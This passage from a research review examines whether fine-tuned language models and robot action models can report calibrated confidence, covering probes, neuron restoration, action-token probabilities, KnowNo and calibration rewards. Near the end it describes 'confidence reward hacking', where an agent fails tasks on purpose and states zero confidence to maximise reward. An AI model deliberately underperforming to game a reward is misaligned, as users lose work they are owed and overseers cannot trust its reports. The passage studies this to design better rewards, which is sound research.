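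The evidence is weaker for MineLLM's poor ranking, the part of the Minecraft result that is hardest to explain. Its AUROC of 0.53 means its confidence ranked its attempts barely better than chance. Most of these studies found that tuned models' confidence was too high, which raises ECE but can leave the ranking intact. Only Wang and colleagues show a clear loss of ranking that depends on the training data, and their model still had an AUROC of 0.77. Familiar data alone probably can't account for a result as poor as MineLLM's.

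Language loss could add to the problem. A model that has become worse at describing uncertainty might default to the same confidence number for every attempt, which would hide any ability it still has to tell its attempts apart internally.

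## Whether the model still registers its uncertainty internally

If a model states 90% confidence before both its successes and its failures, its internal activations may not distinguish the two, or they may differ without affecting what it writes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, treat these as failures of separate abilities. Self-knowledge means that a model's internal states distinguish what it can do from what it can't, and expression means that its words reflect that distinction. Yu, Shah and colleagues attribute the Minecraft result to degenerated language, which concerns expression.

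### What a probe can detect

The usual test for self-knowledge is a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations $h$ at one layer, and label each question, for example as answerable or unanswerable. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$P(\text{unanswerable}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h+b)}}$$

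is high for unanswerable questions and low for the others, and they check the result on new questions. The model itself doesn't change. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier might work out the answer for itself instead of finding it in the activations.

To see whether fine-tuning changed how a model represents uncertainty, one can fit a new probe to the fine-tuned model or reuse a probe fitted to the original. The new probe tests whether the information is present, while the old one tests whether the model still represents it in the same way. Suppose that in the original model, answerable questions produce the activations $(-1,0)$ and unanswerable ones $(1,0)$. A probe with $w=(1,0)$ separates them perfectly. If fine-tuning moves the two groups to $(0,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, the old probe gives both the same score, but a new probe with $w=(0,1)$ still separates them perfectly.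 If the old probe works, fine-tuning has probably not changed that representation. If it fails, the information may still be present in a different form, which could explain why the confidence estimators stopped working on Ren and colleagues' search agent.

### A model that stopped admitting ignorance

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. Afterwards the model gave fewer responses admitting ignorance and more made-up answers on FalseQA, where the unanswerable questions have a false premise (along the lines of "How long does a whale's egg take to hatch?").

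They then trained the model on examples of declining questions beyond its knowledge, and its honesty recovered sharply within 60 gradient steps. They take this as evidence that the model had kept its self-knowledge. The evidence is weak on its own, because 60 steps might also be enough to teach the habit to a model that never had it, and they don't report a comparison with such a model.

Probes give better evidence that the model still registers its uncertainty. New probes fitted to the fine-tuned model separated answerable from unanswerable questions well at every layer. Probes fitted before the HotpotQA training also kept a high AUROC on the fine-tuned model without refitting. The result held whether the fine-tuning used LoRA or updated all the weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's expression of uncertainty but left its self-knowledge intact.

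A question with a false premise is unanswerable for everyone, though. A probe could detect the mismatch between whales and eggs without detecting anything about which facts this particular model has learned. The experiment shows that the fine-tuned model still registered a reason to decline and often didn't act on it. It provides less evidence about whether the model can recognise an ordinary question it can't answer.

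### Restoring selected neurons

If the knowledge is intact, repairing the expression might take only a small change. Shi and colleagues' method resets some of the model's neurons, where a neuron is one row of a weight matrix:

1. **Score the neurons.** Using 128 examples of honest answering and 128 of the new task, they estimate how much each neuron matters to each. If the scores are $s_{\text{hon}}$ and $s_{\text{task}}$, the neuron's priority is $s_{\text{hon}}\log(s_{\text{hon}}/s_{\text{task}})$, which is high when it matters a lot for honesty and less for the task.
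2. **Choose where to act.** They take the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keep only the 40% of layers where fine-tuning changed those neurons most.
3. **Restore.** The chosen neurons, about 20% of the model's parameters, get back their values from before the fine-tuning.
4. **Compensate.** The restored neurons no longer match their neighbours, which keep their fine-tuned values. A further adjustment brings the layer's output on the honesty examples closer to that of the original model.

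The procedure took about four minutes, less than half as long as the fastest retraining method in the comparison. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.3% against 30.65%). Honesty was tested on five sets of questions, using two measures. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines with the share of its refusals that are justified. The refusal gap is the percentage of unanswerable questions the model declines minus the percentage of answerable questions it declines.

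| Test | F1: fine-tuned | F1: restored | Gap: fine-tuned | Gap: restored | Gap: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FalseQA | 56.5 | 68.3 | 23.3 | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| NEC (invented concepts) | 35.5 | 71.9 | 13.8 | 35.8 | 24.0 |
| RefuNQ | 32.4 | 71.7 | 17.1 | 38.0 | 45.2 |
| KUQ | 68.5 | 82.9 | 50.1 | 62.0 | 55.9 |
| SelfAware | 67.0 | 69.4 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 51.6 |

The method has the largest gap on three of the tests. On RefuNQ, two retraining methods have larger gaps. On FalseQA, the method's gap is smaller than that of the unrepaired fine-tuned model, as it also was when the experiment was repeated with medical questions (25.7 against 28.6).

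F1 went up on FalseQA because the restored model declines far more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. If half the questions have a false premise, the two measures imply that the fine-tuned model declined about 50% of the unanswerable questions and 26% of the answerable ones, while the restored model declined about 89% and 71%. A model that declined every question would have an F1 of 67, almost as high as the restored model's 68.3. The probes had worked well on FalseQA, so the knowledge they detected still wasn't reflected in the model's answers.

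The choice of neurons also matters less than the method's reasoning would lead one to expect. Across the five tests, the fine-tuned model had an average gap of 31.1, and the full method raised it to 42.6. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with the same compensation, raised it to 36.3, nearly half of the full method's improvement. As with the merged robot models, putting original weights back can restore an ability that was lost as well as one that was blocked, so the probes are still the main evidence that self-knowledge is preserved.

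### Where the stated number comes from

*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces how a model produces the confidence number it states. The researchers had two 3-billion-parameter chat models answer factual questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 99. They took confident wrong answers, replaced each with the correct answer in the conversation, and measured how much the model's preference for high numbers over low ones fell. They then looked for the connections inside the model responsible for this change.

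A small part of the network produced most of the preference for high numbers. Keeping only the 3,000 most important connections, fewer than 0.6% of the total, preserved at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

This part of the network responds very little to whether an answer is true. In one of the models, inserting the correct answer lowered the preference for high numbers by 8.5 points, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model had been confident in its own answer and lost a similar amount of confidence whichever of the three replaced it. However, Zhao, He and colleagues chose cases in which the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. In cases where it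 raised confidence, they found a different set of components, with no overlap among the top ten. Their result therefore describes how one kind of overconfidence arises, and the truth of an answer may still affect the number through other parts of the model.

Suppressing these components greatly reduces expected calibration error (ECE). On one set of questions, the Qwen model's ECE fell from 0.551 to 0.103. But Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, reduced it to 0.016 and also did better in the three other reported comparisons. After the intervention, the Qwen model's Brier score was 0.159. The model answered about a fifth of these questions correctly, so it would have scored about the same by stating 20% every time. The intervention mostly lowered the model's confidence and did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. MineLLM's low AUROC means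 that its confidence separates them poorly, so suppressing a component like this might not help it much.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also looked for information about accuracy inside the model. They asked three open models each question 50 times to measure how often each model answered correctly. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted this rate fairly well, explaining up to 55% of the variance on new questions. A second probe predicted the model's stated confidence. The two probes relied on nearly unrelated directions in the activations, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The activations therefore contained information about the model's likely accuracy that its stated confidence largely did not reflect.

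They used the first probe to correct the number:

1. The probe reads the activations and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly.
2. In a separate run, the model states its confidence without solving the problem. During this run, they add a multiple of the direction that controls stated confidence, choosing the multiple that should bring the number to the probe's estimate.

On mathematics problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The corrected number is the probe's estimate, which the model has been made to repeat. Its accuracy shows how good the internal information is, but not that the model could have used that information unaided.

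They found that directions taken from base models also changed the stated confidence of the instruction-tuned versions, lowering it from 88% to 11% in Llama's case. This suggests that the internal control for stated confidence survived instruction tuning. They don't report whether a probe for accuracy, fitted to the base model, also works on the tuned one, so their evidence doesn't show whether self-knowledge survived too.

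Training can also connect a model's internal uncertainty to the confidence it states. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for stating its confidence accurately, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Its accuracy and the overall structure of its activations hardly changed. They think the training sharpened a signal the model already had. All of these experiments used question answering, and none of the models had been trained to act.

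### Signs of failure inside robot models

Robot models carry internal signs of failure. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) recorded the last-layer activations of three VLAs during successful and failed episodes. It trained two small networks to turn these activations into a failure score, then tested them on tasks not used in training. The table gives the AUROC for the simpler network, using the highest score in each episode.

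| Robot model | Simulated tasks | AUROC: familiar tasks | AUROC: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | LIBERO | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST | LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| π0 | LIBERO | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| π0 (reproduction) | SimplerEnv | 0.90 | 0.85 |

On new tasks, this network did better on average than any existing method tested (0.78 against 0.74), although measures of how much the robot's planned actions varied did slightly better for π0-FAST and π0.

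OpenVLA and π0-FAST are among the VLAs that did very badly on language tests, yet activations from versions of these models predicted failure well above chance. A model can therefore lose nearly all of its ability to answer questions and still carry information about whether it is succeeding.

That information may only reflect what has already gone wrong. If the robot drops a pot, the activations reflect the camera's image of the pot on the floor. A detector scored over the whole episode therefore gets credit for detecting failures that a person watching could already see. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that detectors trained on activations from after the mistake learn what a failed attempt looks like rather than what comes before one. They marked the moment of failure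 by hand and trained a detector only on activations from before it. At the same rate of false alarms, this improved early detection by up to 30% over the best competing trained detector. So some of the signal comes before the visible mistake, when a stated confidence would be most useful.

*Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares π0.5 with its original model, PaliGemma, and is the closest thing to a before-and-after test in robots. It fitted a separate probe to each model to predict how much of a task remained. A robot that falls behind the usual schedule is probably failing, so the same probe can also detect failures. The π0.5 probe explained 83% of the variance in progress and detected failed episodes with an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 69% and 0.88 for the PaliGemma probe. The training that left π0.5 unable to answer most questions seems to have improved its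 internal representation of task progress.

The difference in failure detection is small, and elsewhere in the paper the AUROC for π0.5 is 0.91. The score also rises with elapsed time, so an episode that drags on looks like a failure whatever the activations contain. (Time can't explain everything, since a probe of another robot-trained model scored only 0.61 with the same method.)

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a probe can mislead. The first probe of π0.5 predicted progress almost perfectly, but its output barely changed when the researchers kept the same images and changed the instruction from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there. Its predictions apparently depended on the images and not on which task the robot was supposed to do. A second probe, trained with swapped instructions, did respond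 to them, but it explained only 33% of the variance in progress.

They also tested whether π0.5 uses the information. They changed the activations in an early layer so that the probe's output would place the robot further along. The change had disappeared by the next layer, and the robot's actions did not shift towards those of a later stage. The model could still track progress in some other form, and the action test used only five demonstrations. But a probe can read a quantity accurately even when changing that quantity doesn't affect what the model does. The same could be true of a probe that detects likely failure in a model that keeps stating 90% confidence.

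### From unanswerable questions to unfinished tasks

Shi and colleagues' result doesn't transfer directly to an agent, because fine-tuning is meant to change an agent's chance of finishing a task, whereas a question with a false premise stays unanswerable however much the model learns. The agent's chance depends on its own skill, the controller that carries out its plans and what happens along the way. If Llama 2 registered internally that it couldn't obtain a diamond, and STEVE kept that representation unchanged, the representation would now be wrong. A probe trained on the original model could therefore pass its transfer test on an agent whose self-knowledge was out of date.

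The type of fine-tuning also matters. Fine-tuning on HotpotQA teaches a model to write short answers, and Shi and colleagues found that the signal survived both LoRA and full fine-tuning. MineLLM and STEVE also learned to write text, using LoRA, so many of their internal representations probably survived too. Learning motor commands changes a model's weights so much that a probe trained on the original model might fail even if the information remained. The evidence for VLAs comes from new probes, which show that information about failure is present but not that it is the same information the original model had.

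### What a probe of MineLLM or STEVE would have to find

The probe would predict whether the episode succeeds from the model's activations at the moment the model states its confidence. Comparing the probe's AUROC with that of the stated confidence, before and after the Minecraft training, would distinguish between several explanations. "Yes" in the table means an AUROC clearly above 0.5.

| Before: probe | Before: stated confidence | After: probe | After: stated confidence | Explanation it supports |
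|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Fine-tuning damaged expression |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | Fine-tuning damaged self-knowledge |
| Yes | No | Yes | No | The model could never express what it registered |
| No | No | No | No | The model never registered its chances |

The probe would also have to beat a guess based on task difficulty alone. Knowing only whether a task was easy, medium or hard would have given GPT-4V an AUROC of about 0.80, so a probe could score well just by recognising diamond tasks. Comparing attempts at the same task would avoid this, but Yu, Shah and colleagues ran only five per task. Their 150 episodes are also too few for a probe with thousands of inputs, which could separate them by chance. Gu and colleagues collected 60 episodes for each of their real-robot tasks.

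The "before" columns would be harder to fill. The probe must predict the model's own success, so untuned Llama 2 would have to play the game itself. If it succeeded in 2% of attempts, as the larger Llama 2 did on basic tasks in Qin and colleagues' system, 150 attempts would produce only about three successes.

Even the first row wouldn't prove that losing language caused STEVE's overconfidence. Fluent chat models also hold information about their accuracy that their stated confidence doesn't reflect, so STEVE could have the same gap with its language intact. Miao and Ungar's steering method could help distinguish these explanations by finding the direction that controls stated confidence in Llama 2 and applying it to STEVE. If STEVE then stated low numbers as readily as high ones, and in readable form, it would still have the language to express doubt, and its overconfidence would need another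 explanation.

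## Confidence read from a robot model's action probabilities

Zollo and Zemel tested whether action-token probability predicts success. The model produces this probability with every movement, so unlike a probe, it requires no access to activations and no set of attempts labelled as successes or failures. The first version of their study, from July 2025, covered only OpenVLA, and a later revision added three more VLAs.

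### One number from seven probabilities

OpenVLA describes each movement with seven tokens. Three set how far the hand moves in each direction, three set how it rotates, and one opens or closes the gripper. Suppose it is about to reach for a bowl and picks tokens with these probabilities:

| Sideways | Forward | Up | Roll | Pitch | Yaw | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

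The average is 6.25/7, or about 0.89. Zollo and Zemel treat this average as the robot's confidence that it will complete the task. They mostly use the value from before the first movement, when the robot can still stop without having touched anything.

The model isn't trained to make 0.89 match its chance of success. The probability of this exact movement is the product of the seven numbers, about 0.41, rather than 0.89. The low value for yaw could be harmless if two neighbouring angles would both work.

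Zollo and Zemel compared the average with three other ways of combining the same probabilities. The table gives each method's ECE, averaged over four sets of tasks.

| Rule | Value in the example | OpenVLA | MolmoAct | UniVLA | NORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.89 | 0.170 | 0.116 | 0.123 | 0.140 |
| Geometric mean | 0.88 | 0.160 | 0.113 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Highest | 1.00 | 0.251 | 0.147 | 0.049 | 0.148 |
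| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.220 | 0.083 | 0.336 | 0.442 |

The plain average has the lowest ECE overall, but the best rule differs from model to model. UniVLA's best result, the lowest ECE in the table, comes from taking the highest token probability and is misleading. At least one token usually has a probability very close to 1, so this rule gives almost the same confidence every time, and its ECE is roughly the failure rate. UniVLA failed in only 4% of its attempts, compared with 25% for OpenVLA, so its ECE is low even though the confidence can't identify failures.

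### Calibration in four robot models

The tests used LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm does household tasks such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on a plate. It has four suites of ten tasks. Tasks in the hardest suite, LIBERO-10, combine several steps, such as putting the soup and the tomato sauce in the basket. Each task has 50 starting arrangements, which gives 500 episodes per suite. Zollo and Zemel ran all four models on all four suites and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites, for 22 combinations of model and suite. All the models had already been fine-tuned.

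The table gives the ECE before the first movement, with the success rate in brackets.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.088 (83%) | 0.060 (88%) | 0.151 (76%) | 0.381 (53%) |
| MolmoAct | 0.113 (86%) | 0.046 (94%) | 0.129 (85%) | 0.175 (77%) |
| UniVLA | 0.162 (97%) | 0.082 (96%) | 0.116 (96%) | 0.134 (93%) |
| NORA | 0.099 (89%) | 0.210 (96%) | 0.065 (88%) | 0.184 (67%) |

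In OpenVLA and MolmoAct, ECE rises steadily as success falls. The other two models don't follow this pattern. NORA has its highest ECE on the Object tasks, where it succeeds most often. It succeeds on 96% of them, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of that ECE. NORA must therefore be underconfident on these tasks, with an average confidence between 0.75 and 0.83.

OpenVLA's pattern may arise simply because its confidence hardly changes. A model with a constant confidence of 0.91 and OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO-10 would have an ECE of 0.38 and a Brier score of 0.39, close to OpenVLA's actual 0.381 and 0.398. The same constant would give 0.15 and 0.21 on the Goal tasks, which also matches OpenVLA's scores. So OpenVLA seems to have been about as confident on LIBERO-10, where it completed 53% of tasks, as on the Goal tasks, where it completed 76%.

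Zollo and Zemel ran a similar check on all the models, replacing the confidence in each episode with the model's average confidence for the suite. The Brier scores generally changed little. They conclude that a meaningful part of the difference in calibration between settings comes from how closely average confidence matches average success.

A stricter baseline always forecasts the suite's true success rate $p$, giving it a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. By this calculation, the robots' own confidence does worse than the baseline in all 22 combinations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the success rate in a new setting isn't known in advance, and badly scaled confidence can do worse than the baseline and still rank attempts well. But the unadjusted confidence is a poor forecast of success, even where its ECE is low.

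### Waiting until the middle of the task

Before it moves, the robot has only one view of the scene and an instruction. Zollo and Zemel therefore also measured calibration at 100 points during each episode. In OpenVLA, both ECE and the Brier score improved sharply until about halfway through, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed episodes also tended to be widest around the middle of the episode. Zollo and Zemel suggest letting the robot start with a safe part of the task, such as hovering above a wine glass, before deciding whether it should continue.

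A robot can't use this result directly during an episode, because "halfway" means half of the episode's final length, which nobody knows until the episode ends. Failed episodes often run to the time limit. If a success takes 100 steps and a failure takes 300, their halfway points are steps 50 and 150, so the comparison may partly reflect how long the robot has been moving.

The result also depends on how confidence is combined across steps. Averaging confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally made ECE worse. It gave failed episodes lower confidence than successful ones but compressed all the values into a narrow, overconfident range. As with the Minecraft scores, an average can hide a brief drop in confidence, so *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) proposes taking the highest uncertainty over short windows instead.

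Zollo and Zemel illustrate how a supervisor might use the signal with a robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. Under their rule, the robot would stop if it was close to an object and its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that point in the task. In one episode, confidence dropped below this threshold as the robot gripped the bottle, recovered, and dropped again as it set the bottle down, and the placement failed. In other examples, the rule would have stopped a robot that went on to succeed. These cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how often the rule would help.

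### Averaging over reworded instructions

"Pick up the coffee cup" and "grab the mug" ask for the same thing, but a VLA may respond to them with different probabilities. Zollo and Zemel use this to get a steadier estimate, which they call a prompt ensemble:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, writes 20 rewordings of the instruction.
2. The robot model computes its action-token probability for each one, from the same image.
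3. The average of the 20 values becomes the confidence. The robot still acts on the original instruction.

For OpenVLA, the ensemble cut ECE by 40% on the Spatial and Object tasks (from 0.088 to 0.052 and from 0.060 to 0.036) and by 24% on the Goal tasks. The other models were tested on only one suite, where ECE fell by 7% for NORA and 3% for UniVLA but rose by 1% for MolmoAct. OpenVLA's Brier scores improved by only 3% to 4%, so the ensemble did more to correct the overall level of confidence than to distinguish successful episodes from failed ones.

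The ensemble partly measures confidence in movements the robot won't make. On the three suites where Zollo and Zemel checked this, a reworded instruction produced exactly the same six motion tokens in only 10% to 43% of cases, although most of the differences were small. They think averaging helps because it cancels noise from the choice of words. A less interesting possibility is that unfamiliar wording lowers the model's confidence overall, which would reduce ECE in an overconfident model like OpenVLA.

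The ensemble also had a lower ECE than plain token probability in an independent test by Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), *VLAConf*, which applied both methods to a later variant of OpenVLA. During the task, plain token probability had an ECE of 0.092 and the ensemble 0.028, the lowest of any method they tried on that model. But the ensemble's values, once rescaled, all lay close to the average success rate and barely separated successes from failures. Its Brier score was 0.165, only slightly better than the score of about 0.17 from always forecasting the 78% average success rate. The ensemble also took 713 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 65 for the plain method, though Zollo and Zemel expect the extra delay to be negligible if the model processes all the rewordings at once.

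### Rescaling each part of the movement

Platt scaling fits a single curve to the average probability, so it treats uncertainty about every part of the action alike. In the example above, the model gave the yaw a probability of 0.60 and the gripper 1.00. Swapping those two values would leave the average at 0.89 and the correction unchanged, even if uncertainty about the gripper is a much stronger sign of failure than uncertainty about the yaw.

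Zollo and Zemel instead fit a separate curve for each dimension $d$ and then average the results:

$$\tilde c_t=\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\sigma\!\left(\alpha_d\,\max_k p^{(d)}_{t,k}+\beta_d\right),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\alpha_d$ controls how strongly the corrected value responds to the token's probability, and $\beta_d$ shifts it up or down. The correction doesn't change the robot's movements. In tests on OpenVLA and MolmoAct, the curves were fitted on a random 20% of the episodes and ECE was measured on the rest, and this was repeated 1,000 times. The ECE of individual dimensions differed by up to a factor of two. Separate curves for each dimension consistently did better than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases.

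A single rising curve leaves AUROC unchanged because it can't reorder the attempts. Separate curves for each dimension can, which could make them more useful than the gain in ECE suggests. However, they work only for models whose tokens each control one dimension, which excludes UniVLA and NORA, whose tokens each affect several.

### Certain of the next movement after a failure

Suppose a robot closes its gripper, misses the bowl and lifts the empty gripper. In the demonstrations, lifting always followed closing the gripper, so the model may give the lift a probability near 1 even though the task has already failed.

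On LIBERO-10, action-token probabilities distinguish OpenVLA's failed attempts from its successful ones no better than guessing. *SAFE* tested four scores based on token probability or entropy, and their AUROCs for OpenVLA were between 0.44 and 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. A small network trained on the same model's activations reached 0.73, so the activations contained information about failure that was largely absent from the action probabilities. The token scores did somewhat better for π0-FAST, at 0.47 to 0.69.

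Further training can put it there. Godwin (2026), in *CalVLA*, trained OpenVLA on its own successes and failures. Each training example paired a moment from a successful episode with one from a failed episode of the same task, at about the same fraction of the way through. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the action-token probabilities at the two moments, the loss is

$$\left[\max\left(0,\;0.2-c^+ + c^-\right)\right]^2$$

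The loss reaches zero once the successful episode's confidence is at least 0.2 higher than the failed episode's. If the successful episode has a confidence of 0.92 and the failed one 0.90, the loss is $0.18^2$, or about 0.032, and training widens the gap.

On 100 starting arrangements that Godwin had kept out of training, the AUROC of the least certain token rose from 0.45 to 0.73 after retraining. The robot's success rate averaged 55% over three training runs, compared with 58% before, a difference that could be chance. The AUROC gain is uncertain, because on a separate set of 50 arrangements, which Godwin used to choose the training settings, it was only 0.07 and could also have been chance. A simple probe of the model before retraining had an AUROC of 0.64 on the 100 arrangements, which is not clearly worse than the retrained model's, and the probe did not change the robot's behaviour.

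### KnowNo: asking for help when several plans remain

Probabilities over written plans are easier to interpret, because the options differ in ways that matter. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo on this idea. Its planner is PaLM 2, a Google language model, which they used without any fine-tuning for robot work. Suppose someone asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter:

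1. The planner writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The planner then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the system reads the probability of each letter.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

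The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers. Suppose the planner gave the right option these probabilities in nine earlier scenarios: 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. To keep the right option at least 80% of the time, the system sets the threshold at the eighth highest, 0.30. If a new scenario comes from the same source, the probability of its right option is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of reaching the threshold. If the plastic bowl gets 0.50 and the metal one 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If they get 0.80 and 0.12, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead with it.

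For $N$ earlier scenarios and an allowed error rate $\epsilon$, the threshold is the $\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$-th highest probability, and the set $C$ of remaining options satisfies

$$\Pr(\text{right option}\in C)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

The planner doesn't have to be well calibrated for this to hold. A planner with uninformative probabilities would leave more options in the set and ask for help more often. Ren, Dixit and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E. With help, it chose the right plan 87% of the time, above the 85% target. But it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% for PaLM 2.

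For tasks with several steps, the method takes the lowest probability that the planner gave to a correct option at any step and sets the threshold from those values. The guarantee then covers the whole plan, without the need to combine confidences from separate steps. In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food, the target success rate was 75%. The plan was correct in 76% of trials, and the robot completed the task in 74%. Without help, those figures were 41% and 38%. But the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of the trials.

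The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- **Similar scenarios.** New scenarios must come from the same distribution as the earlier ones (there were 400 of these in the experiments). A robot that moves to a different kitchen may need a new threshold.
- **Correct help.** The person must choose the right option when asked.
- **A complete description.** The text that the planner receives must mention every relevant object.
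- **Successful execution.** The robot must be able to carry out whatever plan it selects.

The last assumption failed noticeably in a real kitchen, where the plan was right 87% of the time but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks. KnowNo's probabilities cover only which plan is right, so they don't account for physical failures such as the gripper slipping. The guarantee is also an average over all scenarios, so the robot could be wrong much more often on one kind of instruction.

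Ren, Dixit and colleagues also asked the planner to state its uncertainty in words. When it had to write "certain" or "uncertain", it did reasonably well at some success rates, but the user couldn't set a target rate. When it had to list the plausible options itself, it did worse than with any other method. This is some evidence that an untuned planner's probabilities can be more useful than what it writes, although neither prompt asked for a numerical confidence.

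### Action probabilities and stated confidence

The outputs of fine-tuned action models can contain a usable confidence signal, but it often needs rescaling or further training. On the hardest LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA's raw signal was useless for ranking attempts. The evidence comes mostly from simulated tasks that resemble the models' training data. Flow-matching models such as π0.5 have no action tokens, so Huang, Gu and colleagues read confidence from their internal activations instead.

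None of this shows that a VLA could state its confidence. Zollo and Zemel write that current VLAs can't be expected to answer questions about their confidence in an action, which fits the severe language loss that other researchers measured. Their study therefore has no stated confidence to compare with the action probabilities. (Text agents allow that comparison because they can provide both.)

The study also doesn't test the models before fine-tuning. It is unclear what such a test would measure for action tokens, because a general VLM hasn't learned what they mean and its probabilities for them are unrelated to the task. Action-token probabilities can show how well calibrated a finished robot model is, but not whether training it to act made its calibration worse.

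A planner's probabilities over written options can be compared before and after fine-tuning. Ren, Dixit and colleagues ran KnowNo with an instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2 and found no significant difference in performance. The tuned version chose the right plan 86% of the time, against 87% for the original, asked for help equally often, and left fewer options in its prediction set. This was general instruction tuning, not training to act. Running the same test on Llama 2 and STEVE would show whether the Minecraft training had damaged STEVE's ability to tell good plans from bad ones, without either model having to describe its uncertainty in words.

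## Training agents to report their chance of success

Training a model to act doesn't normally reward it for stating its confidence accurately, but developers can add a reward for this. Several groups have done so for question answering, and Hathidara did it for agents in text environments. These studies each compare a model before and after training.

### Why stating the true probability earns the most

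Suppose an agent states a confidence $c$ and then receives the Brier reward $1-(c-Y)^2$, where $Y$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(c-Y)^2\right]=p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]+(1-p)\left[1-c^2\right]$$

$$=1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c=p$. The agent's average reward is therefore highest when it states its true chance of success. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper.

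For example, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time earns an average of 0.76 if it states 0.6, 0.67 if it states 0.9, and 0.60 if it states 1. The similar reward $1-|c-Y|$ isn't proper, because the same agent would earn an average of 0.52 by stating 0.6 and 0.60 by stating 1. Training with that reward would teach the agent to be overconfident.

### When failing on purpose earns more

The expected reward also contains $p(1-p)$, and an agent can change $p$ by how it acts. With the Brier reward alone, an agent that tries and succeeds 60% of the time earns at most 0.76 on average, while an agent that fails on purpose and states a confidence of 0 earns 1 every time. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They found that it can happen on ordinary datasets when the reward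 allows it.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid the problem by also rewarding success. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

$$R=Y-(c-Y)^2$$

An agent that states $c=p$ then earns $p-p(1-p)=p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the agent never gains by failing on purpose. If the Brier term counted double, however, the agent would earn $p(2p-1)$ on average, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.5. Failing on purpose and stating 0 earns 0, so the agent would do better to give up on any task it would probably fail.

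Even RLCR's reward gives an agent little reason to try hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 0 to 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the expected reward, $p^2$. This may explain a result in *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that search Wikipedia to answer questions. The study compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with RLCR's reward to one trained only to answer correctly. On questions from a source that neither had trained on, accuracy was 21% with RLCR's reward and 35% without it. But the RLCR-trained agent had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.03, against 0.61 for the other, and an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.70. Its ECE and AUROC look almost perfect, but they mean little without the success rate.

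Xuan and colleagues propose a reward that separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. If $c$ is the stated confidence, a right answer earns $1+\beta\left[1-(1-c)^2\right]$ and a wrong one earns $-\beta c^2$, so any right answer earns at least 1 and any wrong one at most 0. (They allow a different $\beta$ for each case, but the rule is proper only if the two are equal.) The best expected reward is $p+\beta p^2$, where $p$ is the chance of success, and it rises with $p$ even when success is unlikely. With this reward, the same model's accuracy was 37%, its ECE 0.19 and its AUROC 0.76. Its stated confidence improved less, but its accuracy did not fall.

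### What carries over to unfamiliar questions

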